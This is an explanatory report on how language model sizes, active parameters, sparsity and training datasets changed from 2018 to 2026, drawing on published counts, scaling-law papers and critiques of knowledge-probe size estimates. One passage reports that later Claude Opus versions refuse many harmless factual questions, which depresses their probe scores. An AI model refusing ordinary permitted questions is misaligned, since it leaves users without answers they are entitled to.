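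In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) described MAI-Thinking-1, which has 1 trillion parameters and activates 35 billion. In October, *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (2026) described a newer model, MAI-Base-2, which reaches the same total of 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 80 billion.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | 117 million | published |
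| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | not known | outside estimate |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion | not known | Erdil's estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 400 billion | not known | Erdil's guess |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | published |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | published |
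| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion | not known | Musk's statement |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | published |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | published |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 1 trillion | 35 billion | published |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | published |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | published |

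Dividing each model's counts by its predecessor's gives the growth:

| Step | Time | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 2 years | 1,500-fold (39-fold a year) | 1,500-fold (39-fold a year) |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 10-fold (2.3-fold a year) | not known |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4-Pro | 16 months | 2.4-fold (1.9-fold a year) | 1.3-fold (1.2-fold a year) |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | about a year | 2.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
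| MAI-Thinking-1 to MAI-Base-2 | 4 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold |

DeepSeek more than doubled its model's total parameters but increased the number active for each token by only a third. Moonshot increased active parameters slightly faster than total parameters, so K3 takes about three times as much compute per training token as K2.

Other developers in Raschka's list have also made larger models. GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, is twice the size of GLM-4.5, released less than seven months earlier, although active parameters rose only from 32 to 40 billion. Tencent's models grew from 295 billion parameters in Hy3 to 770 billion in Hy4 within seven months. Mistral's grew more slowly, from 673 billion to 1 trillion in eleven months.

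This growth comes in jumps, because developers keep one base model for many months and improve it by further training. Moonshot's K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code all have one trillion parameters, the same as K2. The family's largest model did not grow in the eleven months to June 2026, then nearly tripled in size within the next six weeks. DeepSeek kept V3's 671 billion parameters for a full year, through R1 and V3.2.

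Parameter counts are becoming less clear-cut. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion more in a separate component called Engram, which Raschka leaves out of the total. Including them would raise the total by 36 percent. The choice doesn't affect the models in the table above, but it could distort comparisons with future models.

Active parameter counts have a different history from totals. Among dense models, Megatron-Turing (2021) had 530 billion active parameters and Llama 3.1 405B (2024) had 405 billion. The largest active count in Raschka's list is Kimi K3's 104 billion, about a fifth of Megatron-Turing's and less than GPT-3's. Active counts in open models have clearly risen since DeepSeek V3, but from a low base.

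These models are also not quite the most capable. Kimi concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The sizes of the best models are secret, so the evidence about them comes from an executive's remark and from tests of the models' knowledge.

### Musk's figures for Grok

On 15 November 2025 Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 both used a model of 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 had 6 trillion, according to Thompson. If that is right, then in February 2025 Grok 3 was already about 1.7 times the estimated size of GPT-4, while the largest well-known open model had 671 billion parameters. Any dip in model size at xAI would therefore have ended well before open models caught up.

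Musk's figures are better evidence than an outsider's estimate because he runs the company, though nobody can check them. They also leave out active parameters, so they are little help in estimating training compute. Thompson's table, last updated in June 2026, lists no release date for Grok 5.

Thompson had already estimated both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 3 trillion parameters, using evidence such as xAI's supply of chips and the models' benchmark scores, and presents the match with the disclosed number as support for this approach. It does provide some support, but Thompson's estimates are uncertain by up to a factor of two, so matching the number exactly took some luck. The two models also share the same base, so they count as only one test.

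### Estimating size from what a model knows

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate the size of closed models from the rare facts they know instead of from prices. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to have memorized the year an obscure college opened. Earlier research suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more rare facts should have more parameters.

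Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy one asks for the capital of Portugal. Harder ones ask when a particular Taiwanese university opened, or what field a little-known computer scientist works in. Li sorted most of them by testing six models of increasing capability, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into a tier if that tier's model answered it correctly and the next weaker model did not. The hardest tier held questions that none of the six answered correctly.

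Li then plotted the scores of 89 open models against their known sizes. In the first version of the paper, the points lay close to this line:

A = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀ N

A is the score, from 0 to 1, and N is total parameters in billions. Li estimated a closed model's size by putting its score into the equation and solving for N. GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which makes log₁₀ N about 3.99 and N nearly 10,000, or 10 trillion parameters. Using unrounded constants, Li got 9.7 trillion, with a 90 percent interval of about 3 to 29 trillion. The 9.7 trillion estimate spread widely online.

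Such estimates are fragile because each extra percentage point in the score multiplies the estimated size by 1.17, so a seven-point error changes the estimate threefold. GPT-5.5 also scored higher than the open models used to fit the line, so its estimate relied on extending the line past the data.

Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran Li's code and found two faults that mattered. The larger one was in the scoring. A right answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on hard tiers should have been strongly negative. Li reported leaving negative tier scores unchanged, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the average score of models with under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, while the largest open models gained only 0.06.

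Raising the low end of the line made it flatter, so the same difference in score implies a larger difference in estimated size. With the scores as the paper described them, each extra percentage point raises the estimated size by less than 9 percent instead of 17 percent.

The second fault was in the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence judged 131 of the 1,400 to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, most of them among the harder ones. One question asks which country Cape Simpson is in, and its answer key accepts only Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica have Cape Simpsons too. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two researchers with a fair number of citations.

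Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence take this drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, and they don't offer the lower figure as the true size. The estimates for Kimi K2.5, whose size is known, support their criticism. The original line put it at 3.1 trillion parameters, three times the real number, and the corrected line put it at 0.68 trillion, about a third too low.

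Li rewrote the paper in response. The revised version ignores wrong answers instead of penalising them, drops 89 ambiguous questions and uses 93 open models. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion (interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion (interval 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). It leaves out the Gemini 3 models because Gemini 3.1 Pro helped sort the questions, which inflated its score.

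Grok provides a partial check on the revision. Musk's figures put both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters. The first version gave 2.1 trillion for one and 3.2 trillion for the other, while the revised version gives 2.1 and 2.0 trillion. The revised estimates are closer to each other but, if Musk's figures are right, about a third too low. That is well within the revision's stated error of about threefold in either direction.

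Refusals cause errors that the interval doesn't cover. The revised estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, without extended reasoning, rise from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 1.3 trillion for 4.6, then fall to 538 billion and 236 billion for the next two versions. Li doesn't believe that Anthropic shrank the model that much. The later versions refuse to answer far more often, and a refusal is scored the same as not knowing the answer. Estimates for models that often refuse are therefore only lower bounds.

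The same method has given estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Its developers have not stated its size, and only two of the models used to fit Li's line have a trillion or more parameters. GPT-5.5 probably has more than a trillion parameters, but the probes can't establish whether it is larger than Grok 3 or Kimi K3.

The general pattern held up better than the individual estimates. Total parameters predict a model's score better than active parameters do, and Benjamin and Lawrence agree that a mixture of experts with 600 billion parameters stores about as much knowledge as a dense model of that size. They also confirm that newer open models store no more rare facts than older ones of equal size. The probes therefore give a rough measure of total parameters, while price and speed mostly reflect active parameters.

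Comparing the two methods raises doubt about how deep the dip was. GPT-4 scores 68.6 percent and GPT-4o 65.4 percent in Li's revised results. On Li's line, those scores correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters, a 1.6-fold fall, whereas Erdil's estimates imply a ninefold fall. The GPT-4 figure is a third of the usual estimate, so the line may fit that model badly. But OpenAI may also have made GPT-4o much sparser than GPT-4, so that the number of parameters active on each token fell steeply while the total fell much less.

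### Erdil's two forecasts

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, partly because the shift to training smaller models on more data could happen only once. Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. That generation was due around the first half of 2025.

Grok 3 passes this test if Musk's figure is correct. Li's revised estimates for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.0 trillion) and GPT-5 (2.0 trillion) are also above 1.8 trillion, but the intervals around both estimates extend well below it, and Benjamin and Lawrence's corrections put GPT-5 at 1.3 trillion. Claude Opus 4 refused too many questions for its score to mean much.

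Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 on the same test may be fairer, since an error in the line would affect both. GPT-5 scored 7 points higher without extended reasoning, which would make it nearly three times as large on Li's line. Individual models scatter around the line by about that much, so this is weak support. Open models of early 2025 such as Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, were far smaller than GPT-4. The forecast was probably right about the largest closed models, but only xAI has published a figure that could settle the question, and only for its own model.

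The other forecast gave a 60 percent chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation came out. It can't be resolved until 2028. Tenfold growth in three years, or 2.15-fold a year, would take models from Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters in February 2025 to about 12 trillion by December 2026. The largest size anyone at a developer has stated is Musk's 6 trillion for Grok 5, and Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion.

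Model sizes are therefore behind the tenfold path, and the forecast looks likely to come true. The main reason for doubt is that open models have grown about as fast as the tenfold path requires, or faster. But they have been catching up with sizes that closed models reached earlier, and their growth may slow once they reach those sizes.

Erdil also guessed that few customers would want models much larger than 10 trillion parameters. A model with around 100 trillion would have cost about $3,000 per million output tokens on 2024 hardware, and Erdil expected models with 1 to 10 trillion that reason for longer to be better value.

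### How Omdia found growth of 5 percent a year

In spring 2026, the research firm Omdia found much slower growth. Frontier models' parameter counts had grown only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up*. Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell linked the slowdown to agents, which get part of their performance from using tools.

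Growth of 5 percent a year for five years compounds to only 28 percent, so a series that grew at that rate ended close to where it began. Whether this conflicts with the doublings and triplings in the table depends on which models the series included in 2021.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, studied 237 notable systems and found models of up to 2 trillion parameters by 2022, but few with between 20 and 70 billion. The 27 models above that gap showed no upward trend in size between GPT-3's arrival and 2022. The best estimate was that size fell by about 20 percent a year, with an interval from a 60 percent fall to a 60 percent rise.

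A model size that starts at 2 trillion parameters and grows 5 percent a year reaches about 2.6 trillion after five years, which is close to the sizes of Grok 3 and Kimi K3. Omdia's figure is therefore plausible for the largest model at each date, although the news report doesn't list the models Omdia used.

Changing only the starting point, and always ending with Kimi K3 in July 2026, gives these rates:

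| Starting point | Total parameters | Growth per year to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion | 57 percent |
| Largest models by mid-2022 | 2 trillion | 9 percent |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 14 percent |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 billion | 163 percent |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 147 percent |

Growth in model size looks nearly flat when measured from just after the jump of 2020 and 2021, but extremely fast when measured from the bottom of the dip.

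The trend depends as much on which models are counted. Averaging over many models would also flatten it, because developers keep releasing small models alongside their largest. Of the 94 open models in Raschka's list, 15 have a trillion parameters or more and 26 have fewer than 100 billion. Plotting the size of the most capable models would show a deep dip in 2024, which would not appear in a plot of the largest built to date.

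### Plateau, dip or slower growth?

For total parameters, "plateau" is the least accurate of the three words. It describes the record size between 2021 and 2026 fairly well, but not the fall after GPT-4 or the sevenfold rise in open models from Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3. "Dip" describes the years from 2023 to 2025, though total parameters may have fallen less than Erdil thought. "Slower growth" best describes the whole period since GPT-4. Going from 1.8 trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters took 40 months. Even if xAI had released a 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 by December 2026, growth since GPT-4 would be about 38 percent a year, compared with about 130 percent a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

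Published counts of active parameters fell steeply, then partly recovered. Closed models could differ, since neither Musk's statements nor Li's probes reveal how many parameters they use at a time. The rule of six counts only active parameters, so training Kimi K3 takes about a quarter as much compute per token as training Llama 3.1 405B, even though Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters in total. Among models with published counts, bigger totals therefore can't explain any growth in training compute since 2024.

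## What holds model size down, and what lets it rise?

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and developers could have spent it on much bigger models than they built. They didn't, partly because they learned in 2022 that their models were too big for the amount of training they got. A more lasting reason is that bigger models cost more to run once people use them. Mixture-of-experts designs and servers with more memory let model size rise by making extra parameters cheaper.

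### A correction that could happen only once

GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The Chinchilla result raised the recommended ratio to about 20, so the recommended model for Gopher's compute was a quarter of Gopher's size.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked out why Kaplan's advice had been so different. Kaplan's group first found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.88, then adjusted this to 0.73. Porian's group reproduced the unadjusted result with small models, getting 0.84 on one dataset, and fixed one suspected fault at a time:

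- Kaplan's group had left the model's last layer out of the compute count. This layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. It does about a tenth of the work in the larger test models but about nine tenths in the smallest, so small models looked cheaper than they were. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- Every run had a warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose gradually. Small models were still warming up when they should have been finishing. A shorter warm-up for small models gave 0.60.
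- All the models used the same batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments). Choosing this and other optimiser settings separately for each model size gave 0.50, which is Chinchilla's figure.

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way the learning rate falls later in a run, but correcting that lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

Correcting the Chinchilla constants didn't set model size back very far. Under the corrected constants, the best size grows as C^0.51, so it quadruples when compute grows about 15-fold, which takes 20 months at 5-fold a year. At Gemini Ultra's estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the best size for a dense model was already about 700 billion parameters. Yet Erdil estimated the leading closed models of the following year at 200 and 400 billion, so something other than the scaling rule was holding sizes down.

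### Adding the cost of use

The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training and ignores what happens afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the cost of use. Let T be the number of tokens that the model will read and write for its users over its lifetime. Each takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the whole bill for a dense model is

6ND + 2NT

The developer wants a model of a certain quality, meaning a fixed loss, and looks for the N and D that reach it most cheaply. Having 1 percent more parameters adds 1 percent to the whole bill, since N appears in both terms. Having 1 percent more training tokens adds 1 percent to the training term only. At the cheapest combination, an extra FLOP must reduce the loss equally whichever way the developer spends it:

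(αA/N^α) / (6ND + 2NT) = (βB/D^β) / (6ND)

This simplifies to

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + T/(3D))

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and the equation reduces to the Chinchilla condition. Any use makes the bracket larger than 1, so the left side has to be larger than βB/D^β, which means fewer parameters and more training tokens. When T is three times D, serving takes as much compute as training and the bracket equals 2.

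Sardana and colleagues prove that no general formula gives N directly, so they solve the equation numerically. The best size for matching the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model is 16.4 billion parameters if the model will process 5 trillion tokens in use, and 13.6 billion if it will process 10 trillion.

Those figures use the original Chinchilla constants. With the ones that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, a developer who wants to match Chinchilla's loss gets these answers:

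| Tokens processed in use | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Saving on the whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 5.9 × 10²³ | none |
| 1 trillion | 57.7 billion | 1.7 trillion | 30 | 6.0 × 10²³ | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 34.5 billion | 3.7 trillion | 109 | 7.8 × 10²³ | 28% |
| 100 trillion | 21.2 billion | 13.1 trillion | 619 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 61% |

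The saving is relative to serving the same tokens with the 73-billion-parameter model. Heavy use cuts the best model size by 71 percent and nearly triples the training compute, with no change in quality. User demand can therefore increase training compute while reducing model size. But under this equation, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach Chinchilla's loss, however much text it trained on.

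The case for small models is even stronger in dollars, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory while a model generates text. Sardana and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization in training but only 1 percent in generation. For the 30-billion-parameter quality level and about 5 trillion tokens of use, the cheapest model then has 8.6 billion parameters instead of 16.4 billion. One percent is pessimistic, and a provider that serves many users at once should do better, so the right size for a popular model probably lies between the two.

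The last row of the table is the least reliable, because the Chinchilla experiments rarely went beyond 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues later trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at 10,000, a ratio they tried only with their smallest model, but it fell more slowly than a curve fitted to runs at ordinary ratios predicted. The best model for 100 trillion tokens of use is therefore probably somewhat larger than 21 billion parameters.

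### Overtraining in practice

Developers have greatly increased the number of training tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter model in its first Llama family on 1 trillion tokens, the Llama 2 version on 2 trillion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Erdil points to the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The later one trained on 7.5 times as many tokens and so took about 7.5 times the compute.

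Erdil attributes this mainly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which probably far exceeded what providers had planned for. Until then, developers had mostly chosen model sizes to save training compute.

More recently, *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that Microsoft AI tests most new designs at 100 to 200 training tokens per active parameter, which the company considers near the compute-optimal ratio. Its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000 because the goal is a compact model for heavy use. The base model has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.6 trillion tokens, or 967 per active parameter.

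That run took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with 76 to 108 billion active parameters. With the same proportion of experts in use, that model would have had 2 to 3 trillion parameters in total instead of just under 1 trillion, so overtraining alone made the actual model two to three times smaller.

### Distillation and long reasoning

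A developer can also improve a small model by *distillation*, which means training it to imitate a large one. The simplest way is to have the large model write the training text. A developer with access to the large model's internals can also train the small model to match the probabilities the large one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the one token that came next.

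Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, though neither company has confirmed it. If so, some of the fall in size was only in the models that developers sold, since someone still had to train the larger ones. But a model can have few active parameters without distillation. Microsoft AI pre-trained its model without any text written by language models and still chose 35 billion active parameters.

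Reasoning models strengthen the case for small models because they generate so many tokens. If a model produces ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, T rises about 11-fold with no change in what the user receives. In the table above, a tenfold rise from 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens cuts the best size from 34.5 billion to 21.2 billion parameters. Speed also matters more, since the user has to wait for the reasoning to finish.

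A developer can also use cheap tokens to let the model try a problem several times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, work out the best model size when a developer fixes the compute for answering a question as well as the compute for training. A model with a tenth of the parameters gets ten times as many attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

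1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model solves a problem half the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model solves it one time in ten. Given ten attempts, the smaller model has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which makes repeated attempts less useful on average. The researchers account for this by fitting a distribution of question difficulty.

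They fitted their laws to 106 small models and found that the best model was far smaller, and trained for far longer, than one chosen by Chinchilla's rule. They then trained such models, which beat the Chinchilla-style ones when both used the same amount of compute to answer. All of the models had under a billion parameters and did simple tasks, so the result has to be extrapolated a long way to apply to frontier models. The measure also counts a problem as solved if *any* attempt is right. This works for code that a program can test, but is much less useful for an essay or a medical question, where someone has to pick out the good answer.

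Erdil expects long reasoning to favour larger models eventually. A small model may lose track of a long piece of work, or miss patterns that a hard problem depends on, so it gains less from each extra token. As cheaper hardware lets developers afford more computation per question, the best model size should rise again.

### How far can sparsity go?

The serving calculation above is for dense models. In a mixture of experts, N in that calculation includes only the active parameters, so a developer can keep it small while storing far more knowledge in the model. The developer then has to choose the model's *sparsity*, the share of its parameters that are inactive for any one token.

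*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) trained models with many combinations of size and sparsity at several compute budgets. At each budget, the loss kept falling as the models became sparser. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for more training tokens. This probably helps explain why Microsoft AI's best ratio is 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

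They extend the Chinchilla equation like this:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

N is now total parameters, S is sparsity, and 1 − S is roughly the active share. The two new terms grow as the active share shrinks, so sparsity raises the predicted loss. The increase is smaller in larger models because the second term also contains N.

If memory or cost limits a model's total size, extreme sparsity stops being the best choice, because a small model with very few active parameters does too little computation on each token. Abnar and colleagues found that the best sparsity under a size limit rises with that limit and falls as training compute grows. A developer with a lot of compute and a fixed total size should therefore activate a larger share of the model's parameters.

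Without a size limit, a FLOP budget alone gives no reason to stop adding parameters. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a similar law at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, using models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At a fixed FLOP budget, the lowest predicted loss was always at the sparsest setting in their data, where 1.5 percent of the parameters were active.

But developers pay for time on chips, and sparse models use chips inefficiently. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel between them, and the work splits into many small multiplications that leave the hardware partly idle. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, the sparsest setting in one comparison took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the densest. When Sarkar and colleagues fixed the hardware and the time instead (32 GPUs for five days), the best setting was no longer the sparsest one,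 whose predicted loss was 0.031 higher.

Microsoft AI's tests show how the returns diminish. The team compared models that activate 8 experts out of 256, 512 or 1,024, and calculated how much more compute the 256-expert design would need to match each of the others. The figures for the largest models tested were:

| Type of text | 512 experts | 1,024 experts |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1.21 | 1.41 |
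| Code | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Mathematics | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Other science and engineering | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Multilingual | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Weighted average | 1.19 | 1.35 |

Going from 256 to 512 experts improved the model as much as using 19 percent more compute would have, and going from 512 to 1,024 added a gain equivalent to another 14 percent. Each step nearly doubles the number of parameters to store. Microsoft AI chose 512 experts to balance quality against training and serving efficiency.

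The resulting model activates 3.6 percent of its parameters. Other developers have stopped at similar levels, with 3.7 percent in Kimi K3 and 3.1 percent in DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the active share stays around 3 or 4 percent, total parameters can grow only as fast as active ones, and making a model larger will again take more compute per token.

### What extra parameters are good for

Total and active parameters seem to help with different things. Abnar and colleagues compared models of different sparsity that had reached the same pre-training loss. On tests of world knowledge, language understanding and common sense, the loss predicted the score regardless of sparsity. On reading comprehension, the sparser models did worse.

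They suspect that such tasks need reasoning, and that a model with fewer active parameters does too little computation on each token to do it. When they let the models write out their reasoning before answering, mixture-of-experts models improved more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, which fits this explanation. The models were small, though, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold at larger scale.

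*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that adding experts helps a lot on tasks that depend on memory, while the gains on complex reasoning tend to level off. Microsoft AI's figures only partly support this, because general knowledge gained most from extra experts but code was close behind. However, those figures measure how well a model predicts text, and a model can get better at predicting a worked solution without solving more problems itself.

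If this is right, a developer who mainly wants better reasoning has less need to add parameters, because the model can do some of the extra computation by writing out longer reasoning, and only when someone needs it.

### Did memory hold model sizes back?

Each token needs only a few experts, but the next token may need different ones, so all the parameters have to be in fast memory, on chips with fast links between them. Until recently, Nvidia's standard server linked eight chips this way, but its newer GB200 rack links 72.

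Parameters can't fill all of that memory. The chips also have to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and serving many conversations at once is what makes each token cheap. A reasonable rule of thumb is to give the parameters no more than half. At 8 bits, a parameter takes one byte, and at 4 bits, half a byte. That gives these rough limits for efficient serving:

| System | Fast memory | Model size at 8 bits | Model size at 4 bits |
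|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 chips | 0.64 terabytes | 320 billion | 640 billion |
| 8 B200 chips | 1.5 terabytes | 750 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 13.4 terabytes | 6.7 trillion | 13 trillion |

These limits may explain the dip in model size. Developers had enough compute to train bigger models and would have gained from them, but couldn't serve them efficiently until the racks became common, from late 2025 on. The same limit slowed reinforcement learning, which also depends on generating text quickly.

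Some of the evidence fits the idea that memory has held model size down. Grok 3's training compute, estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have suited a model with 620 to 880 billion active parameters, assuming 100 to 200 training tokens for each. If one parameter in 25 were active, the model would have had 15 to 22 trillion in total, but Musk said Grok 3 had 3 trillion. A model that large would also have needed about 100 trillion training tokens, so memory may not have been the only obstacle. Erdil's size estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are close to what eight H100s can serve efficiently. The open models with 2.8 trillion parameters arrived in 2026, once the racks were in use.

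But memory can't explain why models shrank after GPT-4, because memory per server hadn't fallen. An eight-chip server had 640 gigabytes of fast memory with either A100 chips or their successors, H100s. OpenAI served GPT-4 on hardware of that generation, although 1.8 trillion parameters at 8 bits each would fill almost three such servers. By the time smaller models replaced it, demand had risen, which made cheap tokens more valuable.

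Developers could exceed the limit if they accepted slower and more expensive tokens. DeepSeek V3 needs 671 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter, slightly more than an H100 server has, and DeepSeek spread the model's experts over several servers. Grok 3 would have needed at least five servers for its parameters alone.

The choices of developers with newer chips are a more direct test, and two cases don't support the idea that developers were only waiting for more memory. Microsoft AI trained its model on about 8,000 GB200s, and at 8 bits the model's parameters would take up only 7 percent of a rack's memory. The team had measured the gain from doubling the number of experts and decided against doing so. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, trained on 512 B200s over a planned 70 days. The company based its target for total size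 on the training compute it could get in that time, and put fast serving ahead of the compute-optimal design.

Memory limits and weak returns are best understood together. By Microsoft AI's measure, doubling the number of experts helps about as much as adding 14 to 19 percent more training compute. That gain justifies a larger model if it still fits on the same linked chips, but not if every token becomes much more expensive to serve. Memory probably kept widely used models to a few hundred billion parameters in 2024, because the gain from larger models was too small to justify the extra servers. The new racks remove much of the extra serving cost for models of up to several trillion parameters, but the gain from each doubling is still small.

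## Are datasets still growing, and how much human text is left?

Epoch AI estimates that language model datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year on average over about fifteen years, but this rate fits recent years badly. Its table of models, which starts in 2010, includes many academic systems trained on tiny benchmark datasets. Eight models from 2015 to 2018 each have a dataset of about 930,000 tokens, while the smallest dataset from 2024 on has 1.5 trillion. Some of the measured growth therefore probably comes from small academic models dropping out of the table, rather than from big developers using more text.

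Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, figures updated in 2024), used an earlier version of the same database but kept only large language models, about 80 of them from 2010 to 2024. They found that training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.0. Their estimate is the better starting point for judging whether data can keep up with compute.

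### Growth before and after 2024

Published counts for 2026 models vary widely. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, for a model with 400 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, gives 17.5 trillion for the main stage of pre-training. Microsoft AI used 50 trillion for MAI-Base-2, the most for any model in this table:

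| Model | Release | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4.9 (outside estimate) |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 30 (includes images) |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 |
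| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 |
| MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 30 |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 50 |
| AliceAI-Foundation | November 2026 | 17.5 |

Growth between the larger datasets has slowed a lot:

| Step | Time | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Llama 3 | 47 months | 41-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Llama 3 to Qwen3 | 12 months | 2.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Qwen3 to MAI-Base-2 | 18 months | 1.4-fold | 1.25-fold |
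| Llama 3 to MAI-Base-2 | 30 months | 3.3-fold | 1.6-fold |

The amount of training data doubled about every nine months until April 2024 and has doubled about every 17 months since. If the earlier rate of 2.6-fold per year had continued after Llama 3, a model would have trained on roughly 160 trillion tokens by October 2026.

The slowdown is a little smaller than it looks, because the comparison starts with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on far less text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives about 1 trillion tokens, and growth from there to Llama 3's 15 trillion would have been 2.0-fold a year. The rest of the earlier growth was a one-time correction for too little training text, which also made models smaller. Even so, the later rate of 1.6-fold a year is below both 2.0-fold and the 2.2-fold that the Chinchilla split implies when compute grows 5-fold a year.

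One entry in Epoch AI's table would overturn this result, but it looks doubtful. The table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and 23 trillion for a smaller model in the same family released the same day. It is hard to see why OpenAI would have used more than six times as much text for the larger model. Someone seems to have calculated the 150 trillion from the model's compute, since dividing the listed 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 6 and by 150 trillion gives 5.4 billion active parameters, a believable number for a sparse model of that size. That calculation would overstate the pre-training data if much of the compute went into reinforcement learning.

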